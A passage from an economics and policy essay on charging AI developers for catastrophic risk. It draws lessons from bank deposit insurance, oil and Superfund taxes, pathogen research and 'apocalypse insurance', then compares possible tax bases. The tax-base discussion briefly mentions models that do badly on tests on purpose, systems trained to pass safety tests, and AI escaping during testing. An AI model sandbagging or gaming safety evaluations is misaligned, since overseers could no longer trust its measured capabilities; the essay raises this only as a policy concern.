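The same idea could help to divide a charge among AI developers. Companies whose systems share a flaw should each pay more, because those systems might all fail at once, when society is least able to cope. But the method assumes that ordinary bad days resemble a crisis, and AI has no equivalent of the dozen or so bad days that stock markets have every year.

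Several European governments chose a simpler tax after the 2008 crisis and charged banks for the money they borrowed. *Can Taxes Tame the Banks?* (2019), by Michael Devereux, Niels Johannesen and John Vella, found that the levies led banks to rely less on borrowing, which made them safer, but also to buy riskier assets. Total risk fell at banks that already had plenty of capital, but the two effects cancelled out at banks with little capital, which were the most likely to fail.

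A likely reason is that regulators let a bank hold riskier assets if it has more capital. A bank that replaced borrowed money with capital to avoid the levy could therefore take more risk and still obey the rules. Franziska Bremus, Kirsten Schmidt and Lena Tonzer (2020) also found that the levies reduced borrowing, but only where corporate income tax was not too high. Companies can usually deduct interest from their taxable profits, which encourages them to borrow, and in countries with very high tax rates this incentive outweighed the effect of the levy.

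A tax on computing power could have a similar result. A developer might train a smaller model but give it more freedom to act without supervision, or spend less time testing it. The tax would reduce the part of the risk that the government could measure, but the developer could make up for lost profits by increasing the rest.

### Oil spills and toxic waste: taxes on volume

After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress began taxing oil to pay for future spills. The money goes into the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which covers cleanup and compensation when the polluter is unknown or won't pay. The rate began at 5 cents a barrel and had reached 9 cents by 2017. At 9 cents, the tax on a supertanker's cargo of 2 million barrels is $180,000.

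Like the oil tax in Shavell's model, this tax is the same whatever precautions are taken, and the companies that pay it are mostly refiners and importers, which may not run the ships. Large tanker spills became much rarer after 1990, but the law that put the fund into operation also required new tankers to have double hulls and made polluters liable for more of the damage. Those measures give shipping companies direct reasons to prevent spills, so the decline is not evidence that the tax worked.

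The Superfund programme cleans up land contaminated with toxic waste. Congress created it in 1980 and paid for it largely with taxes on crude oil and 42 chemicals. The rates on chemicals ranged from 22 cents to $4.87 a ton, depending on the chemical but not on how safely a factory disposed of its waste. The taxes expired at the end of 1995, and general taxpayers gradually took over more of the cost. Congress brought back the tax on chemicals in 2022, at twice the old rates, and the tax on oil in 2023, at 16.4 cents a barrel.

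Liability gives companies a much better reason to handle waste carefully than the taxes do. Under the Superfund law, the government can make a polluter pay for a clean-up without proving negligence, and one company may have to pay for the whole site even if others also dumped waste there. This works because contaminated land is still there years later, and investigators can often trace the waste to companies that still have money. The taxes pay for cleaning up the sites where they can't. If no company could pay for an AI catastrophe, a tax on volume would not have this kind of liability alongside it to encourage care.

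### Pathogen research: adding the risk to the grant

Research on pandemic viruses resembles advanced AI more closely than banking or oil does, because the harm from an accident could spread around the world and the people who took the risk could never pay for it. In 2012, scientists published experiments that had enabled H5N1 bird flu, which often kills people who catch it, to spread through the air between mammals. Supporters argued that the work would help scientists develop vaccines and spot dangerous strains, while critics feared a laboratory accident or misuse by terrorists. The US government stopped funding such experiments in 2014 and commissioned a study of their risks and benefits. The study quantified many of the risks but not the benefits.

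Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016), in *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, suggested a way to decide which research to fund without measuring its benefits. Scientists would still judge the quality of the research, but independent risk experts would estimate each experiment's expected damage, and the scientist proposing it would add that amount to the cost of the grant. Suppose one project needs $1 million and has a one in a million chance of starting a pandemic that costs $1 trillion. Its expected damage is $1 million, so its full cost is $2 million. A safe project that needs $1.5 million and promises equally good science would be cheaper, so reviewers should choose it.

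The three researchers developed the plan a year later in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), which compares two ways to set the price. Laboratories could be required to buy insurance, which would give insurers a financial reason to estimate the risk accurately. Or a public body could estimate the risk and collect the money itself.

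A pandemic could bankrupt even the largest insurers, so the law would have to limit liability. Insurance also works badly for deliberate misuse. If terrorists made a virus with the help of a published paper, victims would struggle to prove that its authors were liable. Liability for accidents can be hard to prove too. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease escaped through poorly maintained drains at Pirbright in England. Prosecutors could not show that any party had been negligent, so farmers, consumers and governments bore the cost. A central charge avoids this difficulty because nobody has to prove who caused a disaster, but the officials who set it would face political pressure and would lose nothing if they got the price wrong.

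Farquhar and colleagues also warn against raising a laboratory's charge after it reports an accident, since laboratories would then hide accidents and others could not learn from them. They suggest leaving recent accidents out of the calculation, or forbidding insurers to raise premiums because of them. AI developers could hide accidents for the same reason, since they discover many of their own systems' failures. But leaving those failures out of the calculation would discard some of the best evidence about risk. A government could instead charge a developer nothing extra for accidents it reports promptly and a great deal more for accidents it conceals.

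Research might also move to countries without a charge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that many scientists would leave the best laboratories for this reason, and suggest that leading journals could demand proof of insurance before publishing risky work. AI companies do not need journals to sell their products, so a country that charged them would need another means of pressure, such as refusing them access to its market.

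### A dispute over one virus

The size of the charge should depend on the chance that a virus escapes and starts a pandemic, and experts disagreed about that chance far more than they do about the risk from AI. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, the Dutch virologist who led one of the 2012 experiments, replied in 2015 that an infection in his laboratory should spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years.

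Suppose the pandemic would kill 20 million people and each life is valued at $10 million. The laboratory should then pay $20 billion a year based on the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, or about $6,000 a year based on Fouchier's. These amounts differ by a factor of more than 3 million, compared with about 40,000 for the highest and lowest of the AI forecasts described earlier.

Lipsitch and Inglesby began with the accident records of American high-security laboratories. Fouchier argued that those records did not apply to his own laboratory, which had extra protections such as vaccinating its staff and isolating anyone who might be infected. He multiplied together the reductions in risk from each protection. But a single failure could defeat several protections at once, as with the safeguards at Fukushima. For example, a worker who did not realise they were infected would be neither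 treated nor isolated.

The dispute suggests that records of past accidents may not settle an argument about a new danger, because people can disagree about whether the records apply. AI developers could argue, as Fouchier did, that their safeguards make them an exception.

A funder could set a charge without deciding who was right. Even if it were 99% sure that Fouchier was right and gave Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate a 1% chance, the expected harm would be about $200 million a year. A charge of that size would far exceed a typical research grant, so it would amount to a ban. Fouchier's supporters would think it punished good science because of a few pessimists, while the pessimists would think it the only sensible response to a small chance of killing 20 million people.

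No major funder appears to have adopted the proposal. When the US government ended its pause on funding in December 2017, it introduced a special review for the most dangerous projects instead. Reviewers could reject a project or demand changes, but they did not add the expected damage to its cost.

### How much of this applies to AI?

The FDIC could check its risk groups against two decades of bank failures. An AI regulator would have no such record, but nuclear insurers have managed with little evidence. Arceneaux and colleagues report that after more than 60 years, underwriters still set premiums mainly by judgement because there have been so few losses. However, reactors run for decades with much the same design, so an insurer can learn what tends to go wrong with each type, while AI models change too quickly for that.

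Money can also repair much of the harm in these industries. A depositor who gets back every dollar has lost very little, and oil companies can pay to clean a beach. But governments have capped what most of the schemes pay. The nuclear scheme pays at most about $16 billion, and Congress originally let the oil spill fund spend no more than $1 billion on one accident. These capped schemes charge companies for losses up to a limit and leave the public to bear the rest. An upfront charge for AI catastrophes would have to cover the losses above that limit.

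Banks' experience is more encouraging because it suggests that companies respond to a risk-based charge even when the measure of risk is rough. The differences in premiums that changed their behaviour were not small compared with profits, though Shoukry considers them relatively small. The safest savings institutions paid 19 cents more per $100 of deposits than the safest banks, and the gap in premiums between the savings and bank funds reduced savings institutions' return on assets by about a fifth. Moving from the riskiest group to the safest also saved 19 cents more per $100 in the bank fund than in the savings fund. For an AI developer with $20 billion in annual profit, a fifth would be $4 billion, a thousand times the $4 million a year that the safest developer might save under the catastrophe bonds described earlier.

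## Who should receive the money, and does payment make the risk acceptable?

A developer that owes $2 billion for the risk it creates has the same reason to be careful whether the government spends the money on research or distributes it to the public, because a Pigouvian charge changes behaviour through what the developer pays. The main restriction is that developers must not get the money back in proportion to what they paid, since a company that paid $2 billion and received a $2 billion grant for work it already planned to do would have paid nothing overall.

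The revenue from the charge is also a poor guide to how much a government should spend on safety. A charge that works well raises little money, because careful developers owe far less than careless ones. Safety programmes that relied on this revenue would shrink as developers became more careful, even if the remaining risk still justified a large research budget.

### Where the money could go

The government could pay everyone the developer puts at risk. If $2 billion were shared among eight billion people, each would get 25 cents, and delivering each payment would probably cost more than that. Because the danger threatens the whole planet, nobody could move closer to it to collect the money. This avoids a problem with paying the victims of pollution, which economists often warn against because people might move next to a factory to get paid.

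A reserve for victims makes sense only for disasters that leave someone to compensate, and it would fill slowly. If a $10 trillion disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the charge is about $10 billion a year, and the reserve would need 1,000 years to cover the loss. After ten years it would hold about $100 billion, or 1% of the loss. The reserve would be more useful after a $50 billion disaster that bankrupted a small developer, because by then it could pay the victims in full.

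Emergency preparation could include vaccine factories, spare parts for the power grid and plans for shutting down data centres. Suppose $1 billion of preparation would reduce the damage from the $10 trillion disaster by a tenth. If the disaster had a 0.1% chance of happening, the preparation would prevent $1 billion in expected harm, just enough to cover its cost. Much of it would also help in natural pandemics and ordinary blackouts, so it is a fairly safe choice when nobody knows how dangerous AI is. Preparation would do little against an AI system that had already taken control.

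Regulators have a strong claim to a small part of the money because, without inspectors, a government could not tell which developers deserve a lower charge. The rest could go into general revenue, where lawmakers could spend it on whatever does the most good or use it to cut other taxes. Unlike setting money aside for victims, spending it on safety research can make extinction less likely.

### Letting developers choose the research

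Trout would spend at least part of the fees on safety research and let developers help choose the projects. Once developers have to pay for risk, research that makes everyone's systems safer saves all of them money. But this research is what economists call a public good. Developers can use the results without helping to fund them, so each would rather leave the funding to the others.

His solution is quadratic funding, a method that Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed for sponsors who don't know which public goods to support. Developers and research institutions would propose projects, and developers would contribute to the ones they liked. The government would then top up each project until its total reached

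funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one developer's contribution. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the project receives $4 million and the government pays nothing. A project that only one company wants gets no subsidy, because that company can pay for its own benefits.

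An example shows why the formula uses squares. Suppose a project with a budget of F million dollars is worth 2√F million dollars to each of four developers. With ordinary donations, a developer stops giving when another dollar brings it only a dollar of benefit, which happens once the project has $1 million in total. The four developers as a group would gain most from a budget of $16 million. Under quadratic funding, a developer that gives c million while the others give $1 million each gains

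2 × (√c + 3) − c

which is highest when c is 1. Each developer therefore gives $1 million, and the project gets the ideal $16 million. Buterin and colleagues proved the general result. Each contributor gives until their own benefit from one more dollar of funding equals √c divided by the sum of everyone's square roots. These fractions add up to one, so the last dollar of funding is worth exactly a dollar to the whole group.

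The proof counts only the benefits to contributors, so Trout has to rely on the fee to make developers take into account the benefits to everyone else. If the fee were far too low, the research might be worth only a tenth as much to each developer. In the example, each would then give $10,000 and the project would receive $160,000, a hundredth of the right amount.

Even with the right fee, developers would have no financial reason to support research that might show that their systems are more dangerous than experts think, because that finding would raise their fees. A government would have to fund that research directly. Developers might also contribute to projects for their commercial value alone, such as a method that makes a model follow instructions better, although Trout expects projects to need little vetting because the fee shows developers which risks to reduce.

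### Collusion, and what happened in practice

A company could cheat by pretending to be several contributors. If it split $4 million among four subsidiaries, its project would receive $16 million instead of $4 million. Buterin and colleagues calculated that even if a sponsor pays only a tenth of the full amount, one person posing as 20 could double their money. This fraud should be easy to prevent among AI developers, because there are few of them and the government would already know who owes the fee.

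Collusion is harder to stop. Suppose two developers each have $2 million to spend on a favourite project. Each project receives $2 million if the developers support only their own, but $4 million if each gives half of its money to the other's. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) calls this reciprocal backing and describes it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating the other. A developer that accepted its rival's $1 million but spent all of its own $2 million on its own project would get about $5.8 million for that project, while the rival's project would get $1 million. But developers that met in every funding round could punish a cheat in the next one.

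Buterin and colleagues gave a more hopeful example, in which 100 people each give $1,000 to a sham project that shares out whatever it receives. If the sponsor pays a tenth of the full amount, each member gets back $10,000. A member who secretly gives nothing saves $1,000 and loses only $199 of the payout, so the scheme is likely to collapse. At the full rate, the same member would lose $1,990 and would do better to contribute. A smaller subsidy therefore helps to prevent collusion, but it also leaves good research underfunded.

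Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other public goods, has used quadratic funding since 2018. For *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) interviewed eight volunteers who helped manage Gitcoin's funding rounds. Six said the method gave too much to the most popular projects. One said donors lacked the time to read every project description and gave to names they remembered.

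Miller and colleagues attribute the problem to the formula's assumption that contributors are selfish. If people also give to help their friends, the formula counts the same benefit several times, and a large, friendly group can take money from a more useful project. Their new formula increases the subsidy only when people from different groups support a project. Since late 2023, 32 of Gitcoin's 38 rounds have used the new formula or a mixture of the old and new ones. All eight volunteers thought it distributed money better, though one complained that it penalised people who had independently reached the same conclusion.

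That complaint would matter for AI because if five developers all supported the same project, a government would struggle to tell whether they had colluded or had recognised good research. Gitcoin's rounds usually distribute $50,000 to $200,000 among projects with many small donors. They therefore provide little evidence about how a few rival companies would behave when competing for billions, and Trout himself asks for more tests.

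### What goes wrong with dedicated funds

Reserving money for a purpose does not guarantee that a government will spend more on it. If a government already spent $1 billion a year on safety research and a new fund added $2 billion, lawmakers could cut the old budget and use the $1 billion elsewhere. Strict rules can prevent this but may leave the money unspent. For about three decades, until 2014, American nuclear utilities paid into a federal fund for a permanent storage site for their spent fuel, but the country still has no such site.

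A regulator funded by the charge has a worse problem, because it loses income when it shuts a developer down. If five developers each provided $60 million of its $300 million budget, closing one would cut its income by a fifth. Even collecting money for others can create a conflict of interest. The US Minerals Management Service both collected royalties from offshore drilling and regulated drilling safety until 2010, when the government split up the agency after the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster. It would be safer to give the regulator a fixed budget from general taxation and send the charge to the treasury.

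Payments to the public could create a similar dependence. Citizens who received a yearly cheque from AI developers would lose it if the government halted development, so some might oppose a halt even when the danger was growing.

### Apocalypse insurance

In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superhuman AI, argued that developers should pay the people they endanger, an idea he called "apocalypse insurance". Ordinary liability insurance cannot deal with extinction, because an insurer could sell the cover cheaply, knowing it would never have to pay a claim. Soares concluded that developers would have to pay everyone in advance for accepting the risk.

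Soares based the argument on property rights. A company that keeps the profits if a gamble succeeds, but leaves others to bear the losses if it fails, is taking something from them without paying. He wanted to show that even libertarians, who oppose most regulation, should object to this. He offered apocalypse insurance as a principle, not a full scheme, and did not expect any government to adopt it. He favours a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development, enforced by states.

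At $10 million per life, everyone would receive $10 for a one in a million risk of extinction and $100,000 for a 1% risk. Paying everyone the larger amount would cost a developer $800 trillion, more than seven years of world output. Soares would set the price even higher, because he would also charge for the loss of everything humanity might achieve. For a developer whose risk was near 1%, apocalypse insurance would have the same effect as the shutdown he wants.

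Some people would refuse any payment. Let U be the value of a person's life as it is now, and M its value with unlimited money. Someone who cares only about their own life should accept a risk of death p, for a large enough sum, only if

(1 − p) × M > U

If U is 90% of M, the person should refuse any risk above 10%. A rich person who has 99.9% of what money can provide should refuse any risk above 0.1%. Among eight billion people, someone would probably refuse almost any risk. Others who would be happy with $10 would demand millions if they could block the project. A government could overrule them by setting an official price, but it would then be forcing people to sell, as it does when it takes land for a road and compensates the owner.

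Critics also worry that a group could invent an externality to block whatever it disliked. A religious community might claim that God will punish a city for its residents' private lives, and demand payment for the danger. Courts can reject that claim for lack of evidence, whereas they can measure lead dust from a factory. The risk of extinction from AI is harder to judge, because informed people disagree widely about how large it is. The libertarian writer Murray Rothbard held that only immediate and obvious threats justify the use of force, which would rule out charging for a distant and uncertain one. But if a neighbour were stacking dynamite against your house, you would be entitled to stop him before he lit the fuse. Apocalypse insurance therefore needs a trusted body to judge which risks are real, just as a tax does.

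Soares would let developers pay by borrowing against their future success, which creates another loophole. A company that expects to control a tenth of all future wealth could offer humanity an extra 1%, keep 9% for itself and claim to have paid far more than it owed. It would give up nothing today, and nobody could be sure of collecting from a company that had become more powerful than any court. Payment in shares would be more credible, since investors already put a price on them. A developer worth $100 billion that owed $2 billion could hand over 2% of its shares. But the public would then profit from the developer's growth and might become less willing to restrain it.

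### Does a price look like permission?

Once people can pay to do something harmful, they may stop thinking of it as wrong. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested the effect of a fine at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. For four weeks, they recorded how many parents collected their children late. Six randomly chosen centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected at least ten minutes late, and dropped it after 12 weeks. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre each week.

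| Centres | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the day-care centres that introduced a fine and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer several explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine made lateness seem like a service they could buy. Or they may have feared that the centre would expel their child until the fine led them to think a small payment was the worst that would happen. The fine was at least the price of half an hour of babysitting, but it went to the owner, and the teacher who stayed late got nothing extra.

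The evidence is weaker than the study's fame suggests. *Revenge of the Game Theorist* quotes the economist Ariel Rubinstein, who complains that nobody checked the research assistants' records and that he could not get permission to talk to the teachers. *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024) quotes another critic, Nick Brown, who found it suspicious that the number of children at each centre never changed. That objection is less serious, because the published table gives only one enrolment figure per centre and may not show weekly changes. A reader of the same post pointed to an unpublished second experiment in which Gneezy and Rustichini tried to answer Rubinstein's doubts about measurement.

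A fine had the opposite effect in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late collections at the town's 32 children's centres fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013, after the town introduced the fine. The town had consulted parents about the design and explained how lateness affected staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin think these features explain why the result differed from Haifa's, but they compare only one year with the next, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

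An AI charge equal to the full expected harm would, unlike a $2.70 fine, give a developer a strong financial reason to take care, whatever its managers felt about the danger. A token charge would leave the public less safe than no charge if it eased the managers' consciences but was too low to change what the developer spent on care. To avoid suggesting that payment makes the risk acceptable, a government could keep developers liable for damages and reserve the right to stop a dangerous project.

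Payment can also affect whether the people at risk accept the risk. Deschamps and Pénin mention Swiss research from 1997 suggesting that offers of money made people less willing to have a nuclear waste store near their homes. Some may have felt that accepting a store was a civic duty until the offer made it look like a bribe. But in a more recent randomised choice experiment, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found that financial incentives could help overcome people's reluctance to live near nuclear waste.

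### Risk without consent

Someone who takes your kidney and leaves you a fair price has still wronged you, because you never agreed to sell. By the same reasoning, a developer that endangers everyone's life cannot make this acceptable by sending them money. Soares describes the payment as a trade, but a trade requires both sides to agree. If the developer goes ahead when some people would refuse at any price, it overrides their refusal.

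The usual reply is that societies already put a price on small risks of death without asking everyone affected. Aeroplanes occasionally crash into houses, but nobody asks every household under a flight path for permission. If each person could veto every risk to their life, nobody could drive a car or run a power station. Governments use the value of a statistical life to decide which precautions are worth their cost, and most people accept this because they benefit from transport and electricity.

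This reply works well for a one in a million risk from AI, especially if the benefits are widely shared, but less well for a 1% risk. After a plane crash kills a few people, everyone else can help the survivors and improve the next plane. Extinction would kill everyone, including people who refused the risk and children too young to consent. Society tolerates many risks partly because each one is tiny, so its acceptance of flying does not imply that it should accept a far larger risk for a proportionally larger payment.

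An elected government can decide for its citizens whether to accept the risk, and they can vote it out if they disagree. This is weaker than individual consent, but it is how countries decide whether to build nuclear plants or go to war. But Americans are about 4% of the world's population. If the United States charged its developers and kept the money, the other 96% would bear the same risk of extinction without a payment or a vote. Sharing the revenue abroad would give people in other countries a payment, but they would have a say only if their governments helped decide how much risk to allow.

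## What would be taxed in practice, and what have governments proposed?

A government cannot measure a developer's risk directly, so to charge for it, the government has to tax something it can measure. Developers will then try to reduce whatever the government taxes, which makes the public safer only if reducing it makes their systems less dangerous. The table compares six possible tax bases.

| Tax base | How to measure it | Link to catastrophic risk | Easiest way to avoid the tax | Does care lower the bill? |
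|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chip logs and data-centre records | Moderate | Train more efficiently | No |
| Training data multiplied by model size | Chip logs and developers' records | Moderate | Use more computation on less data | No |
| Capability relative to the best model | Standard tests | Strong for some dangers | Hide the best model or do badly on purpose | No |
| Revenue | Company accounts | Weak | Sell AI as part of another product | No |
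| Tokens sold | Billing records | Weak | Use in-house or foreign models | No |
| Safety assessments | Outside testers | Depends on the tests | Train systems to pass the tests | Yes |

### Compute and data

Compute is the easiest tax base to verify, because training a leading model takes many thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable, and therefore more dangerous. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. They can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives it much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost.

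Faivre and Cen point out that a sales tax on data-centre services would miss companies that own their data centres, so the government would have to tax every unit of compute used. They also warn against thresholds. If the charge began at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a developer could stop training just short of that and owe nothing for almost the same model. Safety training and testing also use compute, so a careful developer could owe more than a careless one with an equally capable model. Exempting safety work would solve this, but developers would then label as much of their training as possible as safety work.

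Sammet and Wale proposed a tax on training data on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good. They wanted to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They rejected a flat fee per byte because it would punish harmless work. Someone who counts the most common words on the internet uses a huge amount of data and endangers nobody. Their tax therefore also depends on the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In the simple version they prefer, and leaving aside an exemption for small models,

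tax = k × number of parameters × bytes of new training data

where k is a rate that the government sets for each type of data and keeps adjusting as the technology changes. For example, k would be lower for images than for text, because images take up more bytes.

Sammet and Wale applied the formula to GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, using 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text. A $1 billion tax, about 200 times what they say the training run cost, would require k to be about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ dollars. The tax depends heavily on what counts as training data. Faivre and Cen say that GPT-3 was trained on about 240 billion different tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. At roughly four bytes each, those tokens come to about one terabyte, and the same k would produce a tax of about $21 million.

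For ordinary language models, the data tax would resemble a compute tax. The compute needed to train one is roughly six times its number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so both taxes rise with the amount of data. They differ more when a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving a score, which can take a lot of compute and very little outside data. A data tax would push developers towards that kind of training, whether or not it is safer.

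Sammet and Wale considered a tax that rises much more steeply with model size, which would spare small models and make large ones unaffordable. They preferred the simple version because nobody knows how large a dangerous model has to be. If the tax on a dangerous model is $1 trillion and someone finds a way to build an equally dangerous one with half the parameters, the simple tax falls to $500 billion, which is still unaffordable. A steep enough tax could fall a millionfold, to $1 million. The simple tax also stays the same if a developer splits its data into batches and trains on one batch at a time.

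To enforce the tax, Sammet and Wale would require companies to keep chip logs for at least a year and would treat switching off the logs as serious tax evasion. Because a developer could change one parameter of a finished model and claim it was a new model, Sammet and Wale would count a model as new only if its training started from random or identical numbers.

### Distance from the frontier

One reader of the proposal objected that danger comes mainly from the first company to reach a new level of ability, so taxing another company for training a weaker model afterward does little to reduce the risk. The reader suggested a levy on any model with at least 30% as many parameters as the leading one, with larger models above that threshold taxed more. A government could use test scores instead, since parameter count is a poor guide to ability.

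This base suits misuse better than escape, because the order in which models arrive matters little for escape. It can also fail to reflect an increase in danger across the whole industry. Suppose the best model scores 100 and the levy starts at 30. If every model's score doubles, the threshold rises to 60, and the best model is the same percentage above it as before. A levy on that percentage would not rise, even though every model had become far more capable.

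Developers could also avoid the levy by keeping their best models for internal use, where testers might never see them, or by training models to do badly on the tests. The same reader thought an international licence would be better than a tax, because probably fewer than five companies have a realistic chance of building AGI first. This fits the earlier point that taxes have less of an advantage when only a few similar companies have to respond.

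### Revenue and tokens

Revenue is easy to find in a company's accounts, but a tax on it would miss systems that escape during testing or that developers use only for their own research, because those systems have no customers. Large companies could also hide AI revenue by including AI in the price of other software.

A tax on tokens also misses the training that created a model, because it applies only when customers use the model. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the policy group American Action Forum, asks how anyone would identify a single token. Developers decide how to divide text into tokens, so a developer that fitted twice as much text into each token would halve a fixed per-token tax on the same text.

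A fixed tax per token also becomes a larger share of the price as prices fall, as the newsletter The AI Daily Brief points out. A tax of 20 cents per million tokens is 2% of a $10 price, but 20% of a $1 price. Taxing a percentage of the price avoids this problem, but such a tax differs little from a tax on revenue.

### Scores on safety assessments

Safety assessments are the only base in the table that lowers a developer's bill when it takes more care. They also say little about scale, so a government would probably combine them with another measure:

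charge = rate × training compute × safety multiplier

The multiplier would have to vary widely. In the earlier worked example, the right amount of care makes a catastrophe 50 times less likely, so the multiplier should fall from 1 for a careless developer to 0.02 for a careful one. The European bank fund used a range of only 0.8 to 1.5. An AI charge with a range that narrow would give developers little more reason to take care than a flat tax would.

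The law professor Reuven Avi-Yonah (2025), in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, suggests basing tax rates on indices of the harm AI systems do, such as how often they make up facts or infringe copyright. He compares these indices, which would be updated as the technology changed, to the ratings investors use to judge companies' environmental and social records. His plan covers present-day AI and deliberately leaves out superintelligence. An index works much better for false statements, which testers can count in the thousands, than for catastrophes that have never happened.

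Avi-Yonah would also treat each AI system as a legal person, so that the government could tax it separately from its owner. To encourage companies to put each system in its own corporation, he would make owners fully liable for any system they kept outside one. This could be dangerous if applied to catastrophic risk, because a corporation that owns one AI system and little else could pay for even less of the harm than its parent company could, which would weaken the threat of damages.

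Faivre and Cen consider a different design, in which developers whose systems do well on public safety tests pay less tax or none. They warn that companies could learn to pass the tests while leaving the underlying risk almost unchanged. An exemption for everyone who passes would also remove any reason to do better than the pass mark. A sliding scale, with frequently changed tests that developers don't see in advance, would reduce both problems, but the tests could still measure the wrong things.

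### Can a tax target catastrophic risk?

Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk among the externalities of AI, because developers keep the gains from building more powerful systems while the risk is spread across society and future generations. They add that even a catastrophe that never happens does harm, because people fear it and governments spend money on precautions. But they call estimates of its probability and expected harm inherently speculative, and they do not propose a charge equal to the expected harm.

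Faivre and Cen suggest taxing profits above a normal level to address risks from the largest models. This would collect money from the companies that gain most from building such models, but they concede that it would not put a price on any particular danger. In principle, a tax on extra profit hardly changes behaviour, because the plan that earns a company the most before the tax usually earns it the most afterwards too. The tax would also raise nothing from unprofitable companies. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable.

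Faivre and Cen also argue more generally that if a harm is hard to reverse and arises during production, a government should tax the activity that causes it as directly as possible. For catastrophic risk, this supports a charge on training or release instead of one on profits, which may arrive years later or not at all.

In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, the law professor Yonathan Arbel (2025) proposes both rewards and penalties. Companies would get a tax credit for safety research, and customers would get one for buying AI products that had passed a safety certification, much as some governments reward people for buying efficient appliances. Unsafe developers would pay corrective taxes and surcharges, and could have to return earlier tax breaks. The Internal Revenue Service, which already judges claims for research credits, would run the scheme. Arbel would require detailed records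 and use industry benchmarks to prevent companies from passing off ordinary work as safety work, known as "safety-washing".

A credit can make safety research cheaper, but it would have to cover nearly the whole cost to solve the judgment-proof problem. In the worked example, the first dollar the developer spends on care saves it 50 cents in expected losses. A 20% credit reduces the cost of that dollar to 80 cents, so the developer still spends nothing. To make it spend the right amount, $7.8 billion, the government would have to pay 99% of the cost, because the developer can lose only 1% of the possible harm. At that rate, companies would classify almost any spending as safety research. As with a safety standard, the developer would also pay nothing for the danger that remains.

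Arbel's penalties are closer to an upfront charge, but their effect would depend on the company. Taking back tax breaks could hurt Alphabet, Google's parent, which had $18.4 billion of them in 2025, according to figures Ramzanali cites. An unprofitable developer would pay nothing under an income tax surcharge and would gain nothing from a tax credit unless the government paid the credit in cash.

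### Would developers move abroad?

Training can take place almost anywhere with enough chips and electricity, so a charge in one country gives developers a reason to train in another. Readers of the data tax proposal raised this problem, and one compared it with carbon taxes, which have never become global. If a developer moved its training abroad, the country that imposed the charge would have less control over the developer and would still be exposed to any catastrophe that could spread across the world.

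Avi-Yonah would tax AI where its users are, because a company can move its servers more easily than its customers. A country with a large market could charge all developers that sell there for the risk they create worldwide. The tax would not reach developers that sell nothing there, including any that keep their most powerful system for their own use. Sammet and Wale would have an international body monitor countries and adjust the tax. This would close more gaps, but it would require agreement among governments that are competing to lead in AI.

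A charge can be worth having even if one developer avoids it. Suppose five developers each create an independent 1% risk, for a combined risk of about 4.9%. If four of them respond to the charge by cutting their risk to 0.02% and the fifth moves abroad and changes nothing, the combined risk falls to about 1.1%. The charge would do less good, or even cause harm, if the developer that moved took the lead and became more reckless.

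Opponents often make the same argument about a country's whole AI industry. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* warns that taxing computing power could slow innovation and make the United States less competitive. This is a real drawback, and a flat compute tax would impose it on safe and dangerous projects alike. A charge that fell sharply as developers took more care would cost safe developers much less, though they would still have to pay for the precautions.

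Openly released models are harder to tax. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run it without buying tokens or producing revenue for the developer. A tax on use would therefore encourage customers to switch to free models, including foreign ones. The best time to charge is before the developer publishes the weights, while it can still decide not to. The charge should usually be higher for an open release, because the developer can no longer watch for misuse or withdraw the model. But many people who publish models earn little from them and could not pay, so a full charge would often amount to a ban. An exemption would protect useful research on harmless models, but exempting a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be a mistake.

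### Who would bear the cost?

Developers could pass the charge on to their customers. Faivre and Cen note that this is often how a corrective tax works, because higher prices reduce demand for the harmful activity. But they worry that the cost could fall on poorer users and small businesses that build products on other companies' models.

How much of the tax customers pay depends on what is taxed. A tax on each token raises the provider's cost for every sale, giving it a direct reason to raise prices. A charge on a training run is due before the first sale and stays the same regardless of the number of customers. A developer already charging its most profitable price gains nothing by raising it, so in standard theory it bears the charge itself unless the charge drives competitors out of the market. If the charge depends on risk, a safer developer pays less, which helps it compete with a more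 dangerous one.

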